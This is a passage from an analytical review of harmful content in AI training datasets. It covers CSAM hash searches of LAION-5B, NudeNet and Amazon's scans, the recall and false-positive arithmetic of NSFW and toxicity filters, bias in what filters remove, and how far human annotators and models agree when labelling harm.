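Here $n_1$ is 1,147 and $n_2$ is 1,714. Their sum, 2,861, is 625 more than the number of links removed, so $m$ is about 625 and the estimate is roughly 3,100 links. The method assumes that the two searches were independent, but they weren't, because the Canadian centre had helped Thiel validate his matches. Dependence of this kind usually makes the estimate too low, while any links wrongly suspected on Thiel's list would make it too high. The result can't settle the true number, but it shows that 2,236 is better read as a count of the links that could be found with the lists.

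Thiel said that LAION could have excluded every known image of child sexual abuse if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while building the dataset. LAION concluded that its filters alone had not been reliable enough, and likewise recommended that anyone collecting images from the web first obtain hash lists.

### Searches of other training data in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection searched NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive material involving minors, or about one in 1,000. That is some 1,700 times the suspected rate in LAION-5B. A random sample of 500 images would have had a 38% chance of including at least one of them. NudeNet was drawn partly from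 pornographic sites, so the high rate is not surprising, but it affects the tools used to clean other datasets. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet or used it or a classifier trained on it.

Amazon ran a far larger search in 2025, scanning billions of items from the public web before using them to train models, and reported 1,098,047 possible cases of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, later explained that the public had mistaken about 380,000 of these reports, from the first half of the year, for reports of AI-generated images. In January 2026, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) carried Amazon's explanation that it had matched hashes with an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives.

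In an April letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) stated that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the scan's matches and that the other 99.6% were false, so the scan's precision was 0.4%. Amazon doesn't give the exact number of items it scanned. If it was five billion, the false-positive rate was only about one in 4,600, but real cases are so rare that even this rate produces about 250 false matches for every real one. If "billions" means between two and ten billion, the confirmed rate is between one in 460,000 and one in 2.3 million, which is broadly similar to the suspected rate in LAION-5B.

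Other companies' findings are harder to interpret. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 further reports of CSAM in AI training data during 2025 but doesn't state how much data the companies had scanned, so a rate can't be calculated. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found possible CSAM. Anthropic said it also scans its training data but had not reported any CSAM from it.

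Images that aren't on any list of known images remain the largest gap, and finding them requires a classifier. In November 2026 OpenAI released one and described its tests of the classifier. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a few classifiers whose makers disclosed very little. Auditors need published error rates to estimate how many unknown images a dataset contains.

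A hash search of a dialogue corpus would be comparatively quick. At five requests a second, PhotoDNA could check MMDialog's 1.5 million distinct images in three and a half days. If MMDialog had the same rate of suspected abuse images as LAION-5B, it would contain about one. The real figure could be higher, because MMDialog comes from a social network and some of Thiel's matches came from mainstream social media sites.

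## What filters remove and what they miss, 2022 to 2026

Corpus builders who expect harmful items usually run a classifier over the whole collection and delete what it flags. Suppose a corpus has 18 million dialogues, about as many as YTD-18M, and 1% of them are harmful. A filter with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes 144,000 of the 180,000 harmful dialogues and leaves 36,000. It also removes about 178,000 harmless ones, which make up more than half of its deletions.

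With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of harmful dialogues in the filtered corpus is

$$\pi_{\text{left}}=\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

For rare categories this is close to $\pi(1-r)$, which is 0.2% in the example. What stays in the corpus therefore depends almost entirely on recall, while the loss of harmless data depends on the false-positive rate. The second row of this table shows what a stricter setting, with a lower threshold, might do to the same corpus:

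| Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful removed | Harmful left | Harmless discarded | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 144,000 | 36,000 | 178,000 | 0.20% |
| 95% | 5% | 171,000 | 9,000 | 891,000 | 0.05% |

The stricter setting removes 27,000 more harmful dialogues but also another 713,000 harmless ones, about 26 for each additional harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable for removing graphic sexual violence but too high for removing swearing from gaming videos.

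### Checking filters by hand

To place a real filter in such a table, people have to check samples of what it removed and what it kept. The kept sample is harder to use because harmful dialogues are so rare in it. With the 80% filter above, 500 removed dialogues would contain about 220 harmful ones, but 500 kept dialogues would contain only one on average.

In *DIFFUSIONDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) checked two classifiers this way. They had collected 14 million pictures that users of a public chat server made with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written prompts into images. The server banned NSFW pictures, and Stable Diffusion blurred those it detected, but some got through. The team scored every picture and prompt, then labelled 5,000 pictures and 2,000 prompts by hand. Because flags were rare, they chose the samples so that half of the items were flagged.

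| | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 36.0% | 31.5% |
| Recall in the labelled sample | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Adjusted recall | 66.6% | 30.4% |

The adjusted recall is the one that applies to the whole dataset. About 2,500 of the labelled images were flagged, and roughly 790 of these were truly NSFW. The classifier missed only about 22 NSFW images among the other 2,500, which were unflagged, so recall within the sample was 97%. But the full dataset has far more unflagged images than flagged ones. Based on the published figures, each unflagged image in the sample should count about 80 times as much as a flagged one. The 22 misses then count as about 1,800, and recall falls to 30%. This estimate is rough because there were so few misses, and the Wilson interval for the miss rate puts recall between 23% and 40%.

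The same figures imply that the classifier flagged about 1.2% of all the images and that about 1.3% were NSFW. These percentages are close even though two-thirds of the flags were wrong and the classifier missed 70% of the NSFW images, because the numbers of false flags and missed images were nearly equal. For prompts, those numbers differed more, and a flag rate of about 8% corresponds to a prevalence of about 4.5%.

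Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built mOSCAR, a corpus of 303 million web pages in 163 languages, with 1.15 billion images. They tagged an image as NSFW only if two detectors agreed, and removed every page that contained a tagged image. They then checked 1,000 images from the remaining data and found none that were NSFW. Of 1,000 images from the removed pages, 63.4% were NSFW.

By the rule of three, finding no NSFW images in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about 3.4 million images in a corpus of this size. The filter had removed only 0.5% of images. If 63.4% of those were NSFW, the NSFW images it removed made up 0.32% of the total, and nearly as many could remain. The check therefore shows only that the filter's recall was at least about 51%. To show a recall of 90%, the team would have needed a sample of about 8,500 images, all of them clean.

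Some of the 36.6% of removed images that were harmless may have been removed because they shared a page with a flagged image, not because a detector misjudged them. A page about a life-drawing class, for example, might lose its photographs of easels because one picture shows the nude model. Dialogue corpora have the same problem when builders delete whole conversations. MMDialog averages 2.59 pictures per dialogue, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, independently of one another, would remove about 2.6% of the harmless dialogues.

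Futeral and colleagues filtered text with a list of toxic words for each language. They removed a page only if it contained at least two different words from the list, since a single word such as "breast" is often harmless. Even so, when they read 1,000 removed pages in English and 1,000 in French, they found toxic content in only 568, or 28%. They don't report a similar check of the pages the filter kept.

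They also set a deliberately low threshold of 0.4 on a commercial classifier for child sexual abuse images, which removed 0.07% of all images, or one in 1,400. Thiel found suspected abuse images in LAION-5B at a rate of one in 1.8 million. That was a minimum, but even a rate a hundred times higher would account for only 8% of the images removed, so nearly all of them were probably legal. A dataset builder can reasonably accept this loss because it is small and the harm from a single missed image is severe.

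Small samples give even weaker assurance. *OBELICS* (2023), which describes a corpus of 141 million English web pages with their images, reports no NSFW images in a manual check of 250 pages. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is 1.2% of pages, or 1.7 million. The NSFW image filter had removed about 1% of pages, so this sample alone can't establish whether it caught most of the explicit pages or fewer than half.

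### DataComp's threshold and the text it missed

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) filtered 16.8 billion image-caption pairs using Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores text in seven categories, such as insult, threat and sexually explicit language. The team discarded a pair if its caption scored above 0.1 in any category. They had no human labels for setting this threshold, so they chose it by spot-checking a random million captions at several settings. At 0.1, Detoxify flagged 1.4% of the captions as insults and 0.8% as obscene. At 0.01, it flagged 35.0% and 33.4%, so that setting would have discarded over a third of the data. The team still found NSFW captions that scored below 0.1. Detoxify had particular trouble with acronyms, innuendo and languages other than English.

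They compared their own image classifier with Google's commercial detector on 40,000 random images. At a threshold of 0.1, the classifier flagged 14.4% of them and Google flagged 3.5%, so at least three-quarters of the images the classifier flagged had passed Google's check. One column of the published comparison is puzzling because it lists the classifier's false-positive rate relative to Google as 3.6%, but given the two flag rates, the classifier must have flagged at least 11% of the images that Google passed.

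Another column counts two "true positives" from a manual review, and three when the threshold rises to 0.3. A stricter threshold can't produce more correct flags, so the column probably counts explicit images that Google caught and the classifier missed. If so, the classifier missed very few of the explicit images Google found, but it discarded many images that Google rated acceptable. Together the text and image filters removed about 19% of the pairs, or about 3.2 billion. After further steps, the team released 12.8 billion pairs as CommonPool.

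Explicit text remained despite this aggressive filtering. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) used a commercial service to look up the website categories of about 400,000 random image-caption pairs from CommonPool. The service listed the sites behind 4,104 pairs as NSFW, a label that also covered extremism and violence. The researchers read their captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit, including several that used words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl".

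If 211 in 400,000 is typical, the whole pool contains about 6.8 million such captions. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 6.3 to 7.2 million, but that range covers only about one standard error on each side. The 95% Wilson interval is 5.9 to 7.7 million. Both intervals estimate a minimum, because the researchers read only English captions, did not examine the images and skipped sites that the service had not listed as NSFW.

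Hong and colleagues applied a CLIP filter like LAION's to CommonPool, keeping the 30% of pairs whose images and captions matched best. Although the filter was not designed to remove explicit content, it kept only 11 of the 211 explicit captions (5%), probably because the search terms in such captions seldom describe the particular picture. It kept 25% of all pairs from the NSFW sites, so it was much less effective at removing the sites' other content.

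Later builders can also check the output of earlier filters. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used PhotoDNA to check about 6.2 million images from CommonPool for known child sexual abuse material, and removed all 92 matches. The researchers suspect that the matches were false, because Google's Gemini service, which has its own child-safety checks, had not blocked the images. They may well be right about most of the 92, since 6.2 million images would contain only three or four real cases at the rate suspected in LAION-5B, and 99.6% of the matches in Amazon's scan were false. But they don't report confirmation from a child-protection organisation.

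### Using several detectors

Dataset builders who use several detectors can remove an item when any detector flags it, or only when all of them do. Suppose three detectors each have a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Removing items flagged by any detector raises recall to $1-0.3^3$, or 97%, and the false-positive rate to about 3%. Removing only items flagged by all three lowers the false-positive rate to one in a million, but recall drops to 34%. Futeral and colleagues removed an image only when both of their detectors flagged it, because one was biased by gender and the other often flagged pictures with no people in them.

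*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of the same name, with 104 million image-text pairs for training image generators. The team began this filtering stage with 121 million images from several public collections and synthetic sources, and first removed 1.29 million that were missing from LAION's cleaned release. They then ran two public NSFW detectors, Falcon and Bumble, and one of their own, and removed any image that at least one detector flagged. This removed another 1.19 million images, about 1%.

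Aubin and colleagues looked at examples of what each detector had removed. The images just above Bumble's threshold were mostly mildly unsafe or harmless, often showing nude sculptures and paintings. Many of Falcon's rejections were also mild or not clearly unsafe. They accepted these losses to miss fewer explicit images, but don't report what share of the 1.19 million was harmless.

To look for explicit images that all three detectors had missed, they took a small set of known NSFW images, found the 100 most similar pictures and inspected them. They found no further harmful images. This kind of search is efficient if the missed images resemble the starting set, but it could easily miss explicit cartoons if the starting images were all photographs. It also doesn't give an upper limit on prevalence, because the inspected pictures weren't a random sample.

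Combining detectors that make the same mistakes gains little. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested image classifiers and found 58 hateful images that got past both GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and Q16, a smaller classifier. Classifiers also differ in which error they make more often. In one comparison, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones, while another classifier missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. Even the lower false-positive rate would be too high for filtering a large corpus, because it would discard about a sixth of the harmless items.

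### An audit of LLaVA's pretraining data

LLaVA is an open vision-language model that many researchers have copied and extended. The first stage of its training uses 558,000 images with English captions. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues noticed some harmful images among them and used three models to clean the set, as they report in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025).

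LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge images, flagged 7,600 images and wrote a rating, a category and a reason for each. The team gave this output to Command R+, a general language model, which confirmed 7,111 of the flags and dismissed the other 489. Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions with a confidence above 80%. Altogether, the team removed 7,531 image-caption pairs, or 1.35% of the dataset.

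Command R+ worked only from the text, so it could not check whether LlavaGuard had described an image correctly. If LlavaGuard mistook a cordless drill for a gun and reported a man with a weapon, Command R+ would probably confirm the flag because the report was consistent. It also received reports only on flagged images, so it could not catch harmful images that LlavaGuard had missed. Its 94% confirmation rate measures agreement with LlavaGuard's reports rather than precision.

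Kanjula and colleagues did not check the final selection by hand and leave human evaluation to future work. The 1.35% is therefore a flag rate and can't be compared with the human ratings of YTD-18M or MMDialog. Rating 500 random pairs from the 7,531 would have estimated the precision to within about four percentage points. LlavaGuard's nine categories also include weapons, drugs, animal cruelty and disasters, so a news photograph of a flooded town might be flagged.

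The filters flagged 7,111 images and 892 captions but removed only 7,531 pairs, so 472 pairs had both a flagged image and a flagged caption. If the two kinds of flag were unrelated, there would be about 11 such pairs, so harmful images and harmful captions tend to occur together. But 6,639 of the removed pairs, or 88%, had a caption that Toxic-BERT passed. If the image flags are mostly right, a text-only filter like the one for YTD-18M would have left those harmful pairs in.

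Toxic-BERT comes from Detoxify, the same project that Gadre and colleagues used. Teams using Detoxify models set very different thresholds: 0.1 for CommonPool, 0.2 for the captions in *From Pixels to Prose*, 0.5 in the check of *DiffusionDB* and 0.8 here. A caption that scored 0.3 would be flagged in the first two projects but not in the other two, so comparing their flag rates for text is a poor way to tell which dataset is cleaner.

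### Logged chats

Conversations between people and AI models show disagreement between classifiers more clearly, because some collectors released them with little removed. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the chats, and collected about a million text conversations. They ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool on each turn.

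| | Detoxify | OpenAI moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Only about a third of the user turns flagged by either tool were flagged by both. OpenAI's tool flagged 46% of the turns that Detoxify flagged, and Detoxify flagged 62% of those that OpenAI's tool flagged. Zhao and colleagues looked at examples that only one tool had flagged and judged most of those flags correct, though they don't report how many they read. If their judgment holds for the rest, each tool missed many turns that it should have flagged.

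The capture-recapture method applied earlier to two searches of LAION-5B can also be used here. Multiplying the two flagged shares, 8.12% and 6.05%, and dividing by their overlap, 3.73%, gives an estimated prevalence of 13.2% for user turns. As with the LAION searches, wrong flags would make this estimate too high, and shared misses would make it too low. Shared misses could be common because nearly half of the turns in the collection are not in English.

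Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's tool on other collections used to train chatbots:

| Collection | Where the prompts come from | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| ShareGPT | Chats that users chose to share | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourcing | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logged chats (1,000 sampled) | 3.08% | 4.12% |
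| WildChat | Logged chats | 6.05% | 5.18% |

The two logged collections have by far the highest rates. Their users wrote in private and without an account, whereas people who post chats on ShareGPT probably leave out embarrassing ones. The moderation tool labeled 89% of the toxic user turns in WildChat as sexual. Rates measured from logs also depend on the chatbot. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged ChatGPT's turns more often than its users' turns, but the chatbot's rate fell sharply after OpenAI updated the model that June.

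*LMSYS-Chat-1M* warns that its count of 54,427 flagged conversations may be too low. It describes a test on about 110 messages, mostly harmful ones that an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation tool had missed. The newer version scored only 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Because the test consists mostly of messages the earlier version missed, the score doesn't estimate the tool's recall on ordinary chats, but it does show that the newer version still missed many of the same kinds of messages.

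VisionArena is the closest of these collections to a multimodal dialogue corpus because it has images as well as text, but it is also the most heavily screened. Chou and colleagues ended conversations with NSFW images and, before release, removed content with human faces or identifying details. This would remove many selfies, pornographic pictures and photographs meant to humiliate someone. About 15% of the conversations in the main part of the dataset also use pictures that the site offered through a "random image" button. An audit of the published chats would therefore probably understate how much harmful material users sent.

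### Whose harmless content disappears

The false-positive rate is an average, and some kinds of content have much higher rates than others. Suppose 5% of the harmless dialogues in the opening example involve a particular group, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of these. The overall false-positive rate would still be 1% if the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the rest. The group would then account for a quarter of the 178,000 harmless dialogues lost, five times its share of all harmless dialogues.

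NSFW filters appear to wrongly flag pictures of women in particular. *OBELICS* reports that its classifier labelled many ordinary portraits of women as pornography, but not portraits of men, and that it also misjudged people of colour more often. *OBELICS* therefore uses a threshold that produces fewer false positives. The gender-biased detector that Futeral and colleagues describe appears to be the same open-source classifier, so these are not two independent findings. However, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of image generators, cites a 2023 investigation which found that NSFW detectors in general tend to flag women more than men.

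NSFW filters also wrongly flag art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on collections in which its researchers considered every image acceptable. Each classifier flagged between 7.4% and 35.8% of pictures from the art site WikiArt as unsafe, and between 21.5% and 47.9% of contemporary works that had previously faced censorship. Such a filter would be especially likely to remove a museum's posts, and the replies to them, from a dialogue corpus.

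Text filters have similar problems. Futeral and colleagues acknowledge that their list of adult terms probably removes harmless writing by communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way. They accepted this because they prioritized recall over precision. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods those reports described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

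*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that both training-data filters and guardrails, which screen a finished model's inputs and outputs, flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of what a training-data filter flagged and 91.3% of what a guardrail flagged. These percentages are weaker evidence of a fault than they appear, since most flags for a rare category are false even with a fairly accurate classifier. The over-flagging of particular groups is stronger evidence, because rarity alone doesn't explain why a filter would err more often on sentences about transgender people.

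Filters for quality can have the same effect. Hong and colleagues studied who was left in CommonPool after CLIP removed the 70% of image-text pairs that matched worst. English captions passed 48% of the time, which raised their share of the data from 36% to about 57%. Among pictures with a single face, a commercial classifier labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than captions that mentioned other identities.

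Part of the difference in the last result may come from discarded pornography, because pornographic sites also use some of these words as search terms and the CLIP filter removed 95% of the explicit captions in the other test. People would have to read a sample of the removed captions to find out how much. Hong and colleagues caution that their figures don't show that a person's identity caused the removal, and that their methods for guessing gender, race and age are unreliable.

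### Deleting or tagging

Dataset creators can keep flagged items, rather than delete them, and publish the classifier's scores. Wang and colleagues did this with their Stable Diffusion images so that researchers could choose their own thresholds. Someone training a model for schools might exclude everything above 0.1, while someone studying art might exclude only the images with the highest scores.

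Keeping harmful material also lets researchers study it and build better detectors. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* left unsafe conversations in for this reason, with the moderation tool's output attached to each message. It also trained a small language model on 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories, along with ordinary messages, and the model's score on the paper's difficult moderation test rose from 0.35 to 0.65.

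Published scores also let outsiders check a filter. Gadre and colleagues calculated NSFW scores for their images and captions but dropped the scores from the release after filtering. The published data therefore don't show whether the explicit captions that Hong and colleagues found had scored just below 0.1 or close to zero. A slightly lower threshold would catch captions just below 0.1, but only a better classifier would catch those close to zero. Aubin and colleagues publish Bumble's score for each image they kept, so users can filter more strictly but can't restore a painting that the detectors wrongly removed.

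The main objection to tagging is that it relies on the same faulty classifiers. At a threshold of 0.5, about 70% of the NSFW images in *DiffusionDB* are scored as safe. Some users will also ignore the scores and train on everything, with effects on their models that deletion might have prevented. Tags can also help people find harmful material, since sorting by NSFW score puts the most explicit images first. Tagging doesn't help people whose intimate photographs are in the dataset without their consent, and child sexual abuse material can't be kept at all, even with a tag.

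Rewriting the text is a third option. Singla and colleagues had Gemini write new captions for 16 million web images. Detoxify flagged 0.13% of the new captions, compared with 0.75% of the originals. Rewriting removes a slur while keeping the image, but degrading images also stay in the dataset, and a model may describe them in neutral words that a text filter would pass. The new captions also contained more phone numbers and email addresses, because Gemini copied text visible in the images. Rewriting dialogue has another drawback, since real conversations are collected to record how people talk.

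Dataset builders who delete flagged items could still keep a random sample of them, excluding anything illegal, so that vetted researchers could see which groups the filter's mistakes affect.

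## How far annotators agree, and whether models can replace them, 2021 to 2026

Audits and checks of filters treat people's labels as correct, but people often disagree about what is hateful or obscene. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer, hides much of this disagreement when a category is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 12 of 1,000 dialogues as hate speech, with only two in common. They agree on those two and on the 978 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 98%. Yet they disagree about 20 of the 22 dialogues that at least one of them marked.

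Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator had marked as many dialogues as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.012² + 0.988², or 97.6%, so kappa is 0.16. If half of the dialogues were hateful, the same 98% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

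### Hateful tweets and sexist videos

Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, measured how well trained annotators agree about tweets with images. They took 5,000 tweets from MMHS150K, a collection of 150,000 such tweets in English, choosing half at random and half by searching for 17 terms, such as "wall" and "caravan", to find more veiled hate. Two annotators with at least four weeks' training labelled each tweet as hate, counterspeech (a reply that opposes hate), a reclaimed slur (one that people use about themselves) or none of these.

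The annotators' kappa was 0.40. They initially agreed on 69% of the tweets in the "none" category but on only 29% of the hateful ones. For 51% of all tweets, they disagreed about the label, whether the text or the picture mattered, or whether the hate was explicit. An expert settled these cases.

Botelho and colleagues think most of the disagreement arose because annotators lacked context. A slur may be an attack or a joke between friends, and annotators often can't tell from a single tweet who wrote it. This may also be why they agreed less about explicit hate than about implicit hate, though the guidelines also explained implicit hate in more detail.

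The annotators agreed less when a tweet's meaning depended on both text and picture than when it depended on text alone. Tweets that depended on both were common, making up 61% of those outside the "none" category. A likely reason for the lower agreement is that annotators have to work out how the picture changes the words and don't always reach the same conclusion. The paper comments that the combination helps annotators clarify the meaning, but that would lead to more agreement.

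*MuSeD* (De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators agreed more when they saw the full video than when they saw only its text. Two teams of three people split 400 Spanish-language videos from TikTok and the lightly moderated site BitChute, and labelled each video as sexist or not. They worked first from the transcript and on-screen text, and later from the full video. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, rose from about 0.72 for text to 0.83 for one team and 0.85 for the other. Practice may explain part of the rise, since the teams had already read the same videos' transcripts and met every week to discuss ambiguous cases.

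The kappas from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because kappa depends on the prevalence of harmful items as well as on the annotators' skill. Suppose two annotators each recognise 80% of harmful items and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If 37% of the items are harmful, the share of hate in the final tweet labels, their kappa is 0.69. If 0.5% are harmful, it is 0.23. A kappa from a collection with a high share of hate therefore overstates the agreement to expect in a random sample of dialogues.

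For yes-or-no answers, kappa also nearly equals the correlation that determines an audit's effective sample size. At a kappa of 0.40, three judgments on each of 500 dialogues carry about as much information as 830 independent judgments, which would be enough to keep the 2023 audit's gap in sexual content statistically significant.

### Combining several answers

When annotators disagree, the reported share of harmful dialogues depends on how the auditors combine their answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate the same 1,000 dialogues for hate speech. Ana marks 10, Ben 20 and Chloe 60. All three mark the same four dialogues, exactly two mark another 12, and only one marks another 54. The reported share is 7% if one mark is enough, 1.6% if at least two annotators must agree, and 0.4% if all three must agree.

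| Rule | Count | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator | 70 dialogues | 7.0% |
| Average of all answers | 90 of 3,000 answers | 3.0% |
| Majority | 16 dialogues | 1.6% |
| All three annotators | 4 dialogues | 0.4% |

The average depends heavily on Chloe. Without her, it would be 1.5%.

Measured rates can vary just as much in real data. For *Creating a Multimodal Dataset of Images and Text to Study Abusive Language*, Palmero Aprosio, Menini and Tonelli (2020) showed Instagram pictures to 95 Italian students aged 15 to 18 and asked whether they would make fun of the person who had posted each one. At least two students judged each of 10,777 pictures. Of these, 8.4% got a yes from at least one student, but only 0.9% got a yes from two or more. The average share of yes answers was 3.3%.

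Accepting a single yes also makes the result depend on the number of annotators. Of the pictures that one student judged, 1.6% received a yes, compared with 13.9% receiving at least one yes among those that four students judged. The extra students don't explain the whole rise, because the average share of yes answers was also higher for the pictures with four judges.

Majority voting filters out accidental marks, but it also misses hateful content that few annotators recognise. If three annotators label each dialogue and each ticks the wrong box once in 300 answers, counting any single mark adds about one percentage point to the reported share, and averaging adds 0.3 points. Majority voting adds almost nothing, because two people rarely make the same mistake. But if only three in ten annotators understand a coded antisemitic phrase, at least one of the three will catch it 66% of the time,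 and a majority only 22%. If auditors publish how many dialogues received zero, one, two or three marks, readers can apply their own rule.

### Who the annotators are and what they are asked

Training annotators seems to improve agreement. The crowdworkers who originally labelled MMHS150K had a kappa of 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the trained annotators. The two projects used different categories and samples, so training may not account for all of the difference.

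High agreement doesn't show that annotators represent the public. For *Harm or Humor* (2026), seven volunteers labelled jokes in Arabic and English, and agreement on whether a written joke was harmful reached 92.1%. All seven were university students or graduates. People with less education, or from other countries, might agree with one another just as often but consider different jokes harmful.

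*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, on a scale from 0 to 4. Women gave an average of 1.08 and men 0.85 when asked how harmful an image was to them, and 1.33 and 1.24 when asked how harmful it might be to other people. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators also agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. Asking annotators for personal reactions may therefore make an audit's results depend more on who the annotators are, while asking about other people may lead them to report more harm.

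Small changes in wording can greatly affect how people respond. In a preliminary test, Palmero Aprosio and colleagues found that students almost always said no when asked whether they would insult, harass or offend someone, so the researchers asked about making fun of the person instead. De Grazia and colleagues told their annotators to label videos that report or condemn sexism as not sexist. Without that rule, some annotators might have labeled a woman's account of harassment at work as sexist because it repeats what her boss said.

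Cultural differences are harder to resolve with better wording. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which tests how safely AI models respond to images and text, has annotators judge each response within an assigned cultural context. They rate safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so a response can be tactless without counting as dangerous.

Using one annotator per item saves money but hides these differences. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) used one annotator per item, a quality check and a final audit of a random 10% of the labels. They acknowledge that culture, fatigue and the annotator's reading of the policy can affect labels. A quality check can catch clear mistakes, but measuring how often reasonable people disagree requires independent second labels.

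### Protecting annotators

De Grazia and colleagues note that content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. They paid their annotators €10 an hour, obtained their consent and gave them time at weekly meetings to talk about their emotional reactions. Welo Data, a company that supplied annotators for *Pluralis v0.1*, requires people to opt in to sensitive material and lets them withdraw at any time without consequences. It also limits screen time, schedules breaks and rotates tasks so nobody sees extreme content continuously.

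To protect annotators, De Grazia and colleagues excluded explicitly violent videos, and Palmero Aprosio and colleagues checked the pictures for pornography before the students saw them. Both choices suited their projects, but an audit that removed the worst items first would underestimate prevalence.

Letting people skip items can have the same effect. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, let annotators skip videos when explaining the hidden meanings of 1,000 social-media videos. While doing this, the annotators also recorded sensitive content, labelling 54 videos as racist, 47 as sexual and 41 as dark humour. The team chose the videos by hand and removed hate speech and harassment, so these counts don't estimate prevalence. In an audit, a second annotator could rate the skipped items, and the auditors could report how many both annotators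 skipped.

### What a kappa of 0.42 permits

As far as anyone knows, models can't be traumatised in this way, and they are cheap. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) used one to label videos that TikTok showed to test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. The accounts' stated ages were 13, 16, 19 or 40. The 13 categories of harm included gambling, alcohol and sexually suggestive content as well as hate speech and nudity, so the rates of harmful content are far higher than those for hate speech or pornography alone.

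Two native speakers per country labelled 300 videos in total. They agreed on 80.3%, with a kappa of 0.54, and settled their disagreements together. Four models then labelled the same videos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.17 when given only the caption and transcript, 0.38 with the video file, and 0.42 with eight still frames plus the text. No other model reached 0.30.

Saffari and Pierri then used Gemini on a 10% sample of the 36,971 videos they had collected. They enlarged the sample because some groups were too small, and got about 5,200 usable answers each from the frames and the video files. This cost about $50, or half a cent per answer.

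On the 290 reference videos for which the frame-based version gave an answer, the kappa of 0.42 corresponds to these counts:

| | Gemini: harmful | Gemini: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 52 | 48 |
| People: not harmful | 24 | 166 |

Gemini's recall was 52% and its false-positive rate was 12.6%. That is good enough for a rough total when harm is common, since Gemini flagged 26% of the videos and people marked 34%. For a category found in 0.5% of videos, the same error rates would mean flagging 12.8% of all videos, and 98% of those flags would be wrong. A corpus of mostly innocuous chat might produce fewer false flags, but people would have to check a sample to find out. Gemini was also unreliable about the type of harm, naming the same main category as the annotators for only 15 of the 52 videos that both considered harmful.

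Correcting the totals is difficult with so few reference videos. For France, Saffari and Pierri multiplied Gemini's flag rate by 1.5, the ratio of its precision to its recall on the French reference videos. This raised the rate for the 40-year-old accounts from 32% to 49%, above the corrected 38% for Italy, which had the highest rates at the other ages. Their correction assumes that precision is the same in every age group. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every group, and would raise the 32% to 96%. The published figures imply that Gemini flagged only six of the 18 harmful French reference videos, so its recall on French videos could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. The correction is too uncertain to rank the countries at that age, and Saffari and Pierri also advise caution.

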